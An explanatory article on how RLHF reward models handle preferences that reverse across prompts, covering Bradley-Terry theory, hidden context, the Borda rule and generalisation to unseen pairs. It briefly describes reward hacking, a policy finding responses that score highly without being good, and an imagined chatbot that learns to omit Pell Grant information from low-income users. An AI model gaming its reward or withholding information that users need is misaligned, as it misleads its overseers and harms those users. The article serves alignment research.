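# Preference reversal across prompts and how reward models judge unseen prompt-response pairs

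## Preferences that depend on a prompt, and the model that learns them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's output. Developers train it on human judgments about which of two answers is better, then use its scores in place of a human judge to pick the best of several answers or to train the language model further. Training with these scores is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI and Anthropic used to turn raw language models into the assistants ChatGPT and Claude.

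Which of two answers is better usually depends on the prompt. A three-line summary may be better than a long derivation for one prompt and worse for another. This change in order is a preference reversal across prompts. A reward model has to judge such reversals correctly for its scores to be useful on new prompts, but its training data rarely contain one because a given pair of answers typically appears under a single prompt.

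### Records of preference

The prompt, x, is the text a person gives a language model, and the response, y, is the text the model returns. To collect preferences, developers show annotators a prompt with two responses and ask which is better. Each judgment becomes a record (x, y_w, y_l), where y_w is the chosen response (the winner) and y_l is the rejected one (the loser). According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), these judgments usually come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both.

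Some projects collect rankings instead of single comparisons. Labelers for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, ranked four to nine responses to each prompt (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, all with the same prompt.

People disagree about which answer is better, so the theory treats a preference as a probability. The conditional preference P(y1 ≻ y2 | x) is the probability that y1 is preferred to y2 as an answer to prompt x. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) call this unknown probability the preference oracle in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, and treat each record's label as a random draw from it.

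### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual way to estimate that probability goes back to a model for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a reward under the prompt, r(x, y), which is a single number, and the probability depends on the difference between two rewards:

P(y1 ≻ y2 | x) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic (sigmoid) function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap, Δ(x; y1, y2), and its sign shows which response the model ranks higher under x. If y1 has a reward of 5 and y2 a reward of 3, the gap is 2 and σ(2) = 1 / (1 + 0.135) = 0.88, so the model predicts that y1 will win 88 comparisons in 100. A gap of 0 gives 0.5 and a gap of −2 gives 0.12.

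Rewards of 105 and 103 would also give 0.88, so the level of a reward has no fixed meaning. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, point out that the arbitrary constant added to the rewards can differ from prompt to prompt, since it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. A response that scores 5 under one prompt is therefore not necessarily a better answer than one that scores 3 under another.

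The model's preferences are also necessarily transitive under any one prompt. If y1 scores above y2 and y2 above y3, then y1 scores above y3. Human judgments are not always transitive.

### The training loss and the usual architecture

Training chooses the parameters of r that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. For a single record this means lowering the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

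Some papers write the same quantity as log(1 + e^(r(x, y_l) − r(x, y_w))). The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, 0.69 when the two responses tie, and 2.13 when the chosen response trails by 2. Each training step raises the score of y_w relative to that of y_l in proportion to 1 − σ(Δ). This factor is 0.5 at a tie and 0.88 when the chosen response trails by 2, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) is not quite right to describe the effect as greatest for pairs with similar scores. The factor does shrink as the chosen response's lead grows, so once that lead is wide, for whatever reason, the pair has little more effect on the model.

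Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers, the hidden state, at each one. Its last layer uses these vectors to predict the next token. Developers replace that layer with a linear layer that multiplies the hidden state by learned weights and outputs one number. The model reads the prompt and response as one text, and the number at the final token is the score. Mao and colleagues restrict their analysis to this design, the "sequence classifier", because it is the most common. These models range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

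The network can use the prompt, since the hidden state at the final token can draw on everything before it. But training doesn't necessarily make the network do so, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' rewards.

### Where the scores go

In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. This is the most direct use of a reward model, and the gain depends entirely on how well the reward model ranks the responses.

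In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer makes the high-scoring responses more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The optimizer needs a baseline to tell a high score from a low one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm in the early RLHF systems, trains another large network to predict the reward to be expected. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), dispenses with that network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and assigns each an advantage,

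A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Four responses with scores of 1, 1, 3 and 3 receive advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1. Adding 10 to all four scores would leave the advantages unchanged. *Multi-hop Reasoning via Early Knowledge Alignment* (2025) observes that this relative scoring fits how reward models learn, because they are trained on comparisons among outputs for the same question.

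Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on records (x, y_w, y_l) without a separate reward model. It uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, but with a reward computed from the language model's own probabilities, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, write as

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Here π is the model being trained, π_ref is the model training started from, and β is a constant. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the gap. A reward model can still supply the data by scoring new responses to a prompt. The higher-scoring response becomes y_w and the lower-scoring one becomes y_l, so any ranking errors the reward model makes end up in the records.

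RewardBench is the first widely used test of reward models. Each item has a prompt, a response verified as better, and a worse response. The model scores the two responses separately, and the item counts as a win if the better response scores higher. The final score is the percentage of wins, which would be about 50% with random scoring. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version with 1,865 prompts. Most of its domains have one correct response among four, which lowers the random baseline to 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

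Malik and colleagues also tested whether the benchmark predicts practical usefulness. When 113 reward models each chose among 16 responses per prompt, their average benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. The scores predicted PPO results much less well. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models if they shared the language model's lineage and training prompts. Both benchmarks measure whether a reward model ranks responses correctly under a given prompt, but neither pairs the same responses with a second prompt to check whether the ranking changes when it should.

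### Preference reversal across prompts

Two responses y1 and y2 show a preference reversal across prompts x1 and x2 if

P(y1 ≻ y2 | x1) > 1/2 and P(y1 ≻ y2 | x2) < 1/2.

Under the Bradley-Terry model this is the same as Δ(x1; y1, y2) > 0 > Δ(x2; y1, y2). Suppose that x1 is a request to explain vaccines to a six-year-old and x2 a request to explain them to a medical student. Response y1 compares the immune system to a guard who remembers faces, and y2 describes antigens and memory cells. The rewards might be as follows:

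| Prompt | r(x, y1) | r(x, y2) | Reward gap | P(y1 ≻ y2 given x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, for a child | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| x2, for a medical student | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0.12 |

If the probability of preferring a response falls from 0.9 to 0.6 when the prompt changes, that is not a reversal, although the prompt clearly matters. Two opposite labels don't establish a reversal either, because the definition concerns the underlying probabilities, which take repeated judgments to estimate. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement between annotators as low as about 65% on questions of this kind, so one label from each prompt could differ by chance.

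A prompt-blind model's score depends only on the response, so the gap would be the same in both rows of the table and the model could not represent the reversal.

### The older meaning in behavioural economics

Economists and psychologists have used the phrase "preference reversal" in a different sense since the 1970s. In the classic experiment, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971, participants considered two bets, one with a low probability of a large prize (the $-bet) and one with a high probability of a modest prize (the P-bet). Many participants chose the P-bet but put a higher price on the $-bet when they valued each separately. The opposite combination was rare. David Grether and Charles Plott expected stronger incentives and stricter controls to remove the effect, but it persisted in their 1979 experiments.

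The bets are the same in both tasks and only the method of asking differs. *The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) attributes the effect mainly to the method: people overprice bets with a high payoff and a low probability, because they give payoffs more weight when setting a price than when choosing. Loomes and Pogrebna (2015) also support this explanation in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* They found that the reversals largely disappeared when they inferred the value of each bet from repeated choices between the bet and sums of money, but returned strongly when the same people stated their values directly.

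Related studies keep the method of asking fixed and change the set of options. Li and Zhao (2023), in *Pacos*, asked 647 people to choose a favourite seller of a bathroom scale in each of two markets. In the first, 45% chose seller 3 and 40% chose seller 4. In the second, where the competing offers differed, 25% chose seller 3 and 53% chose seller 4. The ratio between the two sellers' shares therefore fell from 1.13 to 0.47. A model that scores every item independently cannot fit these figures, because it predicts the same ratio whatever else is on offer.

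The standard reward model has the same restriction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as one of the model's limitations that a response receives the same reward regardless of the alternatives, since the competing response is not an input to r(x, y). The model can still represent a preference that reverses across prompts, because the prompt is an input.

### Why a reversal across prompts is not an inconsistency

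The classic reversal in economics is a problem for decision theory because no single scale of value can make the P-bet worth both more and less than the $-bet. The table above contains no such conflict, because its four rewards belong to four different prompt-response pairs and one function r produces all of them. The table is also consistent with transitivity, which constrains the order of responses under a given prompt but does not link the order under x1 to the order under x2.

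Pitis and colleagues explain this with a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen. A value judgment is "basic" if it is meant to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" otherwise. They argue that many, perhaps most, preference judgments about language-model responses are non-basic. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor.

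Their formal model places the utility of a response one step behind the prompt, in the intent i of the person who wrote it:

P(y1 ≻ y2 | i) = σ(u(i, y1) − u(i, y2)).

An annotator infers an intent from the prompt and judges the responses against that intent. The order of two responses can therefore reverse between prompts that express different intents, even though the utility function u stays the same.

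This defence applies only when the prompts ask for different things. If x2 rewords x1 without changing the intent, a reversal is an inconsistency like those in the economic experiments, because only the description has changed, not the options. We therefore need to know whether the difference between two prompts should change the preference before we can count a reversal for or against a reward model.

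## How a change of prompt reverses a preference

A change of prompt can reverse a preference by adding an instruction, naming a different reader, asking a different question, or revealing something about the user's circumstances. The prompt sometimes contains everything a reward model needs to rank the responses correctly, but often the deciding fact is missing, especially when it concerns the user's circumstances.

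### What changes between the prompts

Suppose prompt x1 is "Why is the sky blue? Answer in one sentence" and x2 is "Why is the sky blue? Explain the physics in detail". Response y1 is one sentence about how air scatters blue light more than red, and y2 is four paragraphs on the physics. Both are accurate, but most people would prefer y1 under x1 and y2 under x2. Such instructions complicate attempts to remove length bias, the tendency of reward models to score long answers highly just for being long. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) develops a correction for this bias, but notes that users sometimes explicitly ask for longer and more detailed answers. A correction that deducted the same amount per word under every prompt would penalize y2 even under x2.

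The best answer in the previous section's vaccine example depends on the reader. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) note that a good answer to "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?" also depends on the user's expertise. An answer about the enzymes that build bacterial cell walls suits a biologist but would confuse a ten-year-old. If the prompt doesn't identify the reader, the language model's answer will still suit some readers better than others. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's default answers suited different readers, and the ratings were higher for people with a basic understanding than for experts.

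Changing the question can change which answer is correct. "Ankara" is a better response than "Istanbul" to "What is the capital of Turkey?" but a worse response to "What is the largest city in Turkey?" Annotators should agree almost unanimously on both preferences, because one of the two answers is wrong for each question.

The user's circumstances can matter just as much. Malaviya and colleagues use the question "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants and mental alertness may satisfy most people, but not someone with hypertension. Pitis and colleagues give the example of a student who wants a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An essay covering nutrition and history is better for a nutrition class, and one covering the economics of the pizza industry is better for a business competition. Their Reasonable Preference Reversal datasets consist of pairs like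 this. If the student mentions the class or the competition, the two prompts differ and a reward model can reverse its ranking. If not, two users with opposite preferences send the same prompt x, and no function r(x, y) can rank the essays correctly for both.

A model can also receive information about a user's circumstances through examples of earlier choices. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests a model by reversing the labels on these examples while leaving every prompt and response unchanged. The test uses only reversals that should also change the preferred answer to the new prompt, and counts how often the model's prediction changes as well.

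Many prompts leave something open. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 3,580 queries from five datasets used to evaluate language models. It labelled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information, and a query could have more than one label. Three language models all labelled 1,881 of the queries as needing further context.

It is less clear how often the missing context would reverse people's preferences. Malaviya and colleagues compared three pairs of language models by keeping the responses fixed and showing some evaluators only the query and the two responses, while others also saw follow-up questions with the user's answers. When language models were the judges, adding this context changed the overall winner in all three pairs, although one pair had been almost tied. For example, GPT-4o's win rate against Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 39% to 54%. When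 people judged 100 queries per pair, the same model won each pair with and without the context. Reversals on individual queries may have cancelled out in these totals, but the experiment gives little direct evidence that people's preferences reverse as often as those of automated judges.

### Basic and non-basic judgments

Sen calls a judgment basic if it is meant to hold in all circumstances, and non-basic otherwise. The preference for "Ankara" over "Istanbul" is close to basic once we know that the question is about the capital, because almost nothing else we could learn about the user would reverse it. A preference between two answers about coffee is non-basic even when we know the question, because a single medical fact could reverse it.

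Annotators often have to make non-basic judgments without knowing the facts those judgments depend on. They may have to assume the user's level of education to judge answers to a technical question, or where the user lives to judge answers to a question about etiquette. Pitis and colleagues warn that a model trained on the resulting labels may learn these assumptions along with the preferences.

### The reward as a sum of three parts

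Any reward can be written as

r(x, y) = f(x) + g(y) + h(x, y).

Here f(x) is the prompt offset, which raises or lowers every response to x by the same amount. The term g(y) is the value a response has under any prompt, for example because it is clearly written. The interaction h(x, y) is whatever depends on the particular combination of prompt and response. When we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, f(x) cancels:

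Δ(x; y1, y2) = [g(y1) − g(y2)] + [h(x, y1) − h(x, y2)].

The difference in g is the prompt-free reward gap, Δ_free, and the difference in h is the prompt-related reward gap, Δ_rel(x). Mao and colleagues also divide the reward gap into these two parts.

A preference cannot reverse without the interaction. If h is zero everywhere, then Δ(x1; y1, y2) and Δ(x2; y1, y2) both equal g(y1) − g(y2), but a reversal requires one to be positive and the other negative.

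With the interaction, y1 wins under x1 and loses under x2 exactly when

Δ_rel(x1) > −Δ_free > Δ_rel(x2).

A change of prompt therefore reverses the preference only if the prompt-related gap changes enough to outweigh Δ_free. If y1 is so well written that Δ_free is 5, y1 stays ahead when the prompt-related gap moves from +2 to −2. The prompt-related gap would have to fall below −5 for the order to reverse.

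The two prompts about the sky can serve as a running example, with these rewards:

| Prompt | r(x, y1) | r(x, y2) | Reward gap | P(y1 ≻ y2 given x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, one sentence | 2 | −1 | +3 | 0.95 |
| x2, in detail | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |

These four rewards don't determine f, g and h uniquely, because we can add any function of y to g and subtract it from h without changing r. One convention is to make h average zero over the prompts and over the responses. Then f is 0.5 for both prompts, g(y1) is 0.5 and g(y2) is −0.5. The interaction h is +1 when the length of the response matches the request and −1 when it doesn't. The prompt-free gap is therefore +1 in favour of y1. The prompt-related gap is +2 under x1 and −2 under x2, so the total gaps are +3 and −1. Another convention would give a different Δ_free, but the difference of 4 between the two totals would still come entirely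 from h.

### Prompts as partial statements of intent

The intent-utility formalism of Pitis and colleagues explains where the interaction comes from. It includes the utility u(i, y) of response y for a user with intent i, the distribution p(i) of intents among users, and the probability p(x | i) that a user with intent i writes prompt x. The last two determine p(i | x), the probability of each intent given the prompt. A more detailed prompt concentrates this probability on fewer intents.

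Pitis and colleagues define the utility of a response under a prompt as its average over these intents. The reward gap is then an average too:

Δ(x; y1, y2) = Σ_i p(i | x) [u(i, y1) − u(i, y2)].

If every intent favours y1, this average is positive whatever the weights, so changing the prompt cannot reverse the preference. A reversal requires some intents that favour y1, others that favour y2, and two prompts that weight them differently.

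A third prompt, x3, is just "Why is the sky blue?" If 30% of the people who send it want one sentence and 70% want the detailed physics, with the same gaps as before, the average gap is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × (−1) = 0.2. The one-sentence answer is slightly ahead even though most users want detail, because the minority's preference is stronger.

### A bound on the reward model's error

Pitis and colleagues use this averaging to divide a reward model's error into two parts. Let z be a piece of context that the prompt leaves out, such as "the user wants one sentence". Write Δ_z for the true reward gap when we add z to the prompt, and Δ̂_z for the model's estimate of it. Let p(z | x) be the true probability of the context and p̂(z | x) the probability the model in effect assumes. The true and estimated gaps for the original prompt are

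Δ = Σ_z p(z | x) Δ_z and Δ̂ = Σ_z p̂(z | x) Δ̂_z.

Subtract one from the other, then add and subtract Σ_z p(z | x) Δ̂_z:

Δ − Δ̂ = Σ_z p(z | x)(Δ_z − Δ̂_z) + Σ_z Δ̂_z (p(z | x) − p̂(z | x)).

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ_z p(z | x) |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ_z |Δ̂_z| |p(z | x) − p̂(z | x)|.

The sum that contains |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| is the context-specific prediction error, which measures how badly the model ranks responses when given the context. The other sum is the context-inference error, which measures how badly the model infers the context. A wrong inference matters more when the model predicts a large gap between the responses in that context.

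For x3, a model could estimate both gaps exactly but put the share of users who want one sentence at 20% when the true figure is 30%. Its prediction error would be zero and its inference error would be 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.4. It would estimate the overall gap as 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, when the true gap is +0.2, and so rank the wrong response first.

The bound limits the size of the error, so it doesn't determine how often the model will rank responses wrongly. An error of 0.4 is enough to reverse a gap of 0.2 but not a gap of 3. The bound also assumes that the model's score is an average over contexts, but standard training never produces an explicit p̂(z | x).

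The division leaves open how much context to specify. With no added context, all the error is prediction error. At the other extreme, z could name the preferred response, which would make prediction trivial but inferring z as hard as writing the answer. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that the trade-off between these extremes is smooth. They also suggest that annotators' time may be better spent specifying context than ranking answers to ambiguous prompts, since there are probably fewer plausible contexts than possible answers.

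### Hidden context and the Borda rule

The bound treats the response with the higher average utility as correct, but annotators only choose between responses, and their choices don't show how strongly they prefer one. If the people who judge x3 have the same mix of intents as its users, y1, the one-sentence answer, wins 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.27 = 0.47 of the comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices gives a reward gap of about −0.1 and ranks the detailed answer first, even though the one-sentence answer has the higher average utility. The two rankings disagree whenever between 25% and 34% of users want one sentence.

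Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, derive the general rule. They define hidden context as anything that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. It may be the annotator's identity, the standard the annotator is applying, or a passing lapse of judgment. For n possible responses to a prompt, the Borda count of response a is

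BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_b P(a ≻ b),

where the comparison of a with itself counts as 1/2. This is the average probability that a beats a randomly chosen response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks responses by their Borda counts. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival ranked lower on each ballot.

The result follows from the condition for the lowest possible loss. At that point the number of wins the model predicts for each response matches the number in the data:

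Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a ≻ b) = n × BC(a).

The left side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that all pairs are compared equally often, and that the model can assign any reward to any response. Real datasets often have only one pair per prompt, and for a single pair, ranking by Borda count is the same as taking a majority vote.

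With three responses, the Borda rule can even rank a response above one that most users prefer. In one of the paper's examples, response A has a utility of 10 for 60% of users and 0 for the rest. Response B has a utility of 3 for 90% of users and 1 for the other 10%, all of whom get 0 from A. Response C has a utility of 2 for everyone. A beats B in 60% of comparisons and has the higher average utility, 6 against 2.8. But A beats C only 60% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. The Borda counts are 0.57 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.33 for C, so the reward model ranks B first, though it would have ranked A first if nobody had compared C with the others.

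Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the practical risk with an imagined chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which spares most users a minor annoyance but deprives low-income applicants of information they need to afford college.

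Average utility and the Borda count rank responses in the same order if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. But in general, no method can recover average utility from comparisons alone. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everyone. If B is worth 3 to half of the users and −1 to the other half, its average is 1. If B is instead worth 1 to the first half and −3 to the other, its average is −1. Each response wins half the comparisons in both cases, so the data are identical. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves a related limit on adapting to a new person's preferences from choices alone, and proposes recording how long people take to choose. The paper adopts the standard model of decision time, in which people decide faster when their preference is stronger, so the time provides some of the missing information.

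The wording of the prompts affects how much context is hidden. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The data did not state which standard applied, but the prompts gave it away, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite standard, then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained on the mixed labels preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness labels and 52% for one trained only on helpfulness labels.

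When a prompt leaves the context open, the ranking depends on who judged the responses and by what standard. If the share of annotators who want one sentence under x3 rises from 30% to 40%, y1 wins 54% of the comparisons instead of 47%, and the learned preference reverses even though the prompt hasn't changed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a model that predicts a range of possible rewards for each response, where a wide range indicates disagreement. In one version, ranking responses by the low end of the range instead of the mean cut the preference for harmful answers from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. Pitis and colleagues object that a wide range shows that users want different things but not what the present user wants, so the ambiguity remains. They would rather specify or infer the context. But Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that there may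 be no record of the context to learn from, for example when annotators interpret the same instructions differently without realizing it.

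## Unseen combinations and a training loss that does not require the prompt

A dataset can show a reversal only if the same two responses appear under at least two prompts. Suppose instead that developers collect 1,000 prompts with one pair of responses each, and that no response occurs twice. A reward model can score any of the 2,000 responses under any of the 1,000 prompts, which makes 2,000,000 combinations. Training covers 2,000 of them, or 0.1%.

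Adding more data of the same kind shrinks the share of prompt-response combinations that training covers. With n prompts and one pair of responses each, training covers 2n of 2n² combinations, a share of 1/n. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained on 51,200 prompts with one pair each in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, which covers 102,400 of about 5.2 billion combinations, or 0.002%.

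Most of the missing combinations don't matter, such as "Ankara" and "Istanbul" as answers to "Why is the sky blue?", but some matter a great deal. An annotator may compare the one-sentence answer with the detailed one only under x1, the prompt that asks for one sentence. The dataset then has no record that the preference should reverse under x2, the prompt that asks for detail.

### Four kinds of unseen query

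Developers use reward models on several kinds of query that the training data don't contain:

| Query | Example | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| A known pair of responses under another prompt | The two answers about the sky, labelled under x1 and scored under x2 | Tests of whether a model uses the prompt |
| Known responses to different prompts, side by side | The one-sentence answer under x1 against "Ankara" under the question about Turkey's capital | Choosing training data from a large pool |
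| A new response to a known prompt | A freshly written answer to x1 | Best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning on prompts from the preference data |
| A new response to a new prompt | An answer to a question that no annotator saw | Everyday use, and reinforcement learning on other prompts |

During training, a policy (the language model that the rewards are meant to improve) writes its own responses, so most of them are new to the reward model. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical procedure called iterative DPO. In each round, the policy writes eight responses to every prompt and trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The prompts come from a different collection than the reward model's training data, so both the prompt and the response are new.

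*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, notes that stronger optimization can also lead a policy to responses unlike those the annotators labelled. The reward model's accuracy on responses like the labelled ones is then a poor guide to its accuracy on the policy's output. The policy may find responses that score highly without being good, which is known as reward hacking.

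Best-of-N selection and iterative DPO both compare responses to the same prompt. Filtering a large dataset also compares responses across prompts, because it keeps the highest-scoring responses in the whole pool. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) studies this use by keeping the top 30% of a pool and checking the selected responses against human ratings. A prompt offset doesn't change which response to a prompt is best, but a large one could bring all of that prompt's responses into the selection. In one experiment, the model that ranked responses to the same prompt most accurately (76.1% of pairs, against 75.3%) selected a worse set from the pool than a model also trained to match each prompt's average rating. The difference was 0.118 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

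While a policy is training, an exact pair of responses from the reward model's training data rarely appears under another prompt, but similar pairs are common. For example, the policy may write a short and a long answer to a request for detail, and the reward model may have learned from a similar pair in which the short answer was preferred. A known pair under a new prompt is therefore the simplest case of a more general problem.

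*RMGAP* (2026) is a benchmark for reward models built around this case. Each item has four responses in different styles, and a language model writes a prompt to suit each one. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a longer, chatty one is paired with a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers. A model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses identically under all four prompts. It would put the intended response first under only one of them, and would correctly judge exactly half of the comparisons between the intended response and another response. Three reward models from the Skywork series averaged between 65% and 70% on the benchmark, so they apparently make some use of the prompt but still make many mistakes.

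### How a prompt-blind model can fit the data

Take the 1,000 records again. Give every chosen response a score of +M and every rejected response a score of −M, whatever the prompt. The reward gap is then 2M for every record, and the average loss is

L = log(1 + e^(−2M)).

The prompt-blind model's training loss is 0.127 for M = 1, 0.018 for M = 2 and 0.00005 for M = 5, and it tends to zero as M grows. Because the loss can never be negative, even a model that judges every response perfectly in light of its prompt cannot do better in the limit. Minimizing the training loss therefore does not favor that model over the prompt-blind one.

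Mao and colleagues make this argument informally. There are far more possible responses than records, so different records usually contain different pairs.

A prompt-blind model can bring the training loss arbitrarily close to zero whenever a single ordering of the responses agrees with every label, even if responses recur. For example, if annotators rank four responses to a prompt, each response occurs in three pairs, but with scores of 3M, M, −M and −3M, the loss on all six pairs approaches zero as M grows. The model fails only when the labels form a loop of preferences when the prompts are ignored. The shortest loop is a pair of responses that appears twice with opposite labels.

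### A lower bound of log 2

Suppose that y1 beats y2 under x1, and y2 beats y1 under x2. A prompt-blind model has the same gap Δ = r(y1) − r(y2) in both records. The losses are log(1 + e^(−Δ)) and log(1 + e^Δ), and their average is

½ log[(1 + e^(−Δ))(1 + e^Δ)] = ½ log(2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ)).

The sum e^Δ + e^(−Δ) is at least 2, with equality only when Δ = 0, so the average loss is at least ½ log 4 = log 2, or about 0.693. The prompt-blind model does best by scoring the responses equally, which gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A model that uses the prompt can score y1 far above y2 under x1 and y2 far above y1 under x2, so its loss on the two records can approach zero.

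The same bound applies to longer loops. Suppose y1 beats y2 under one prompt, y2 beats y3 under another, and y3 beats y1 under a third. The three gaps of a prompt-blind model then add up to zero. Because the loss is a convex function of the gap, its average over the three records is smallest when all three gaps are zero, where it is again log 2.

In the running example, the true reward gap between the one-sentence answer and the detailed answer is +3 under x1 and −1 under x2. Suppose the data contain only one record, from x1, in which the one-sentence answer wins. A model that ignores the prompt can score the two answers at 1.5 and −1.5, which gives the correct gap for x1 and a loss of 0.049. The model gives the same gap under x2, so it predicts that the one-sentence answer will win 95% of comparisons under that prompt, when the true rate is 27%.

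Now add a record in which the detailed answer wins under x2. The losses for three models are:

| Model | Loss under x1 | Loss under x2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-blind, gap of 3 | 0.049 | 3.049 | 1.549 |
| Prompt-blind, gap of 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| True rewards | 0.049 | 0.313 | 0.181 |

One added record can separate the models on this pair but has little effect on the loss for a whole dataset. If the other 999 records contain no repeated responses, a prompt-blind model can fit them almost perfectly. Its lowest possible average loss over all 1,001 records is then 2 × 0.693 / 1,001 ≈ 0.0014. For that minimum to reach 0.1, about 14% of the records would have to belong to reversed pairs.

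Using the prompt doesn't always help a model fit opposite labels. If two annotators disagree about the same pair of responses to the same prompt, no model can get an average loss below log 2 on those two records, because the prompt and responses are identical in both.

### From what the loss permits to what networks learn

The argument so far covers only what the training loss permits, not what trained networks do. A list of memorized scores would rank held-out pairs of new responses correctly only half the time. Real reward models usually do much better, so they must have learned something general.

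Hong and colleagues describe a reward model as many small Bradley-Terry models, one for each prompt, merged into a network with a single set of parameters. Training on one prompt therefore affects the network's scores for responses to other prompts. It is unclear whether the network learns general facts about how responses suit prompts or only about responses themselves. A model that gives higher scores to clear, accurate and well-organized text could rank many new pairs correctly without using the prompt.

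The data alone are not enough to answer this. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) argues that a reward model should be able to predict how preferences would change in hypothetical cases, such as if a response were more concise. It also argues that applying the model to unseen texts and contexts depends on assumptions about how the data arose. The paper notes that the people who write the prompts often judge the responses too. Someone who writes short prompts may also like short answers, and then the data would not show whether the preference for brevity came from the prompt or from the person.

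### How one training step changes the reward of an unseen pair

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, work out how learning from one record affects the score of a prompt-response pair that isn't in the data. They first consider the standard architecture, which they call an explicit reward model. Write φ(x, y) for the hidden state at the final token and v for the weights of the linear layer, so that

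r(x, y) = v · φ(x, y).

The dot means that we multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add the results. Razin and colleagues assume that training changes only v and leaves the hidden states fixed. One training step on the record (x, y_w, y_l) then changes the weights by

η (1 − σ(Δ)) [φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l)],

where η is the learning rate and Δ is the reward gap before the step. The new weights apply to every pair the model scores. The reward of an unseen pair (x′, y′) therefore changes by

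η (1 − σ(Δ)) φ(x′, y′) · [φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l)].

The unseen pair's reward rises if its hidden state is more closely aligned with the chosen response's hidden state than with the rejected one's. The pair's words affect its reward only through the hidden state, so a paraphrase of the chosen response can gain reward even if it shares no words with the original, as long as the language model represents the two texts similarly.

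The formula also shows what happens to the same two responses under another prompt. Their gap under x′ changes by

η (1 − σ(Δ)) [φ(x′, y_w) − φ(x′, y_l)] · [φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l)].

If the difference between the two hidden states is almost the same under both prompts, the gap under x′ grows by almost as much as the gap under x. The model then behaves as if it were prompt-blind for this pair, even though it receives the prompt as input. The gap under x′ decreases only if changing the prompt rotates that difference far enough.

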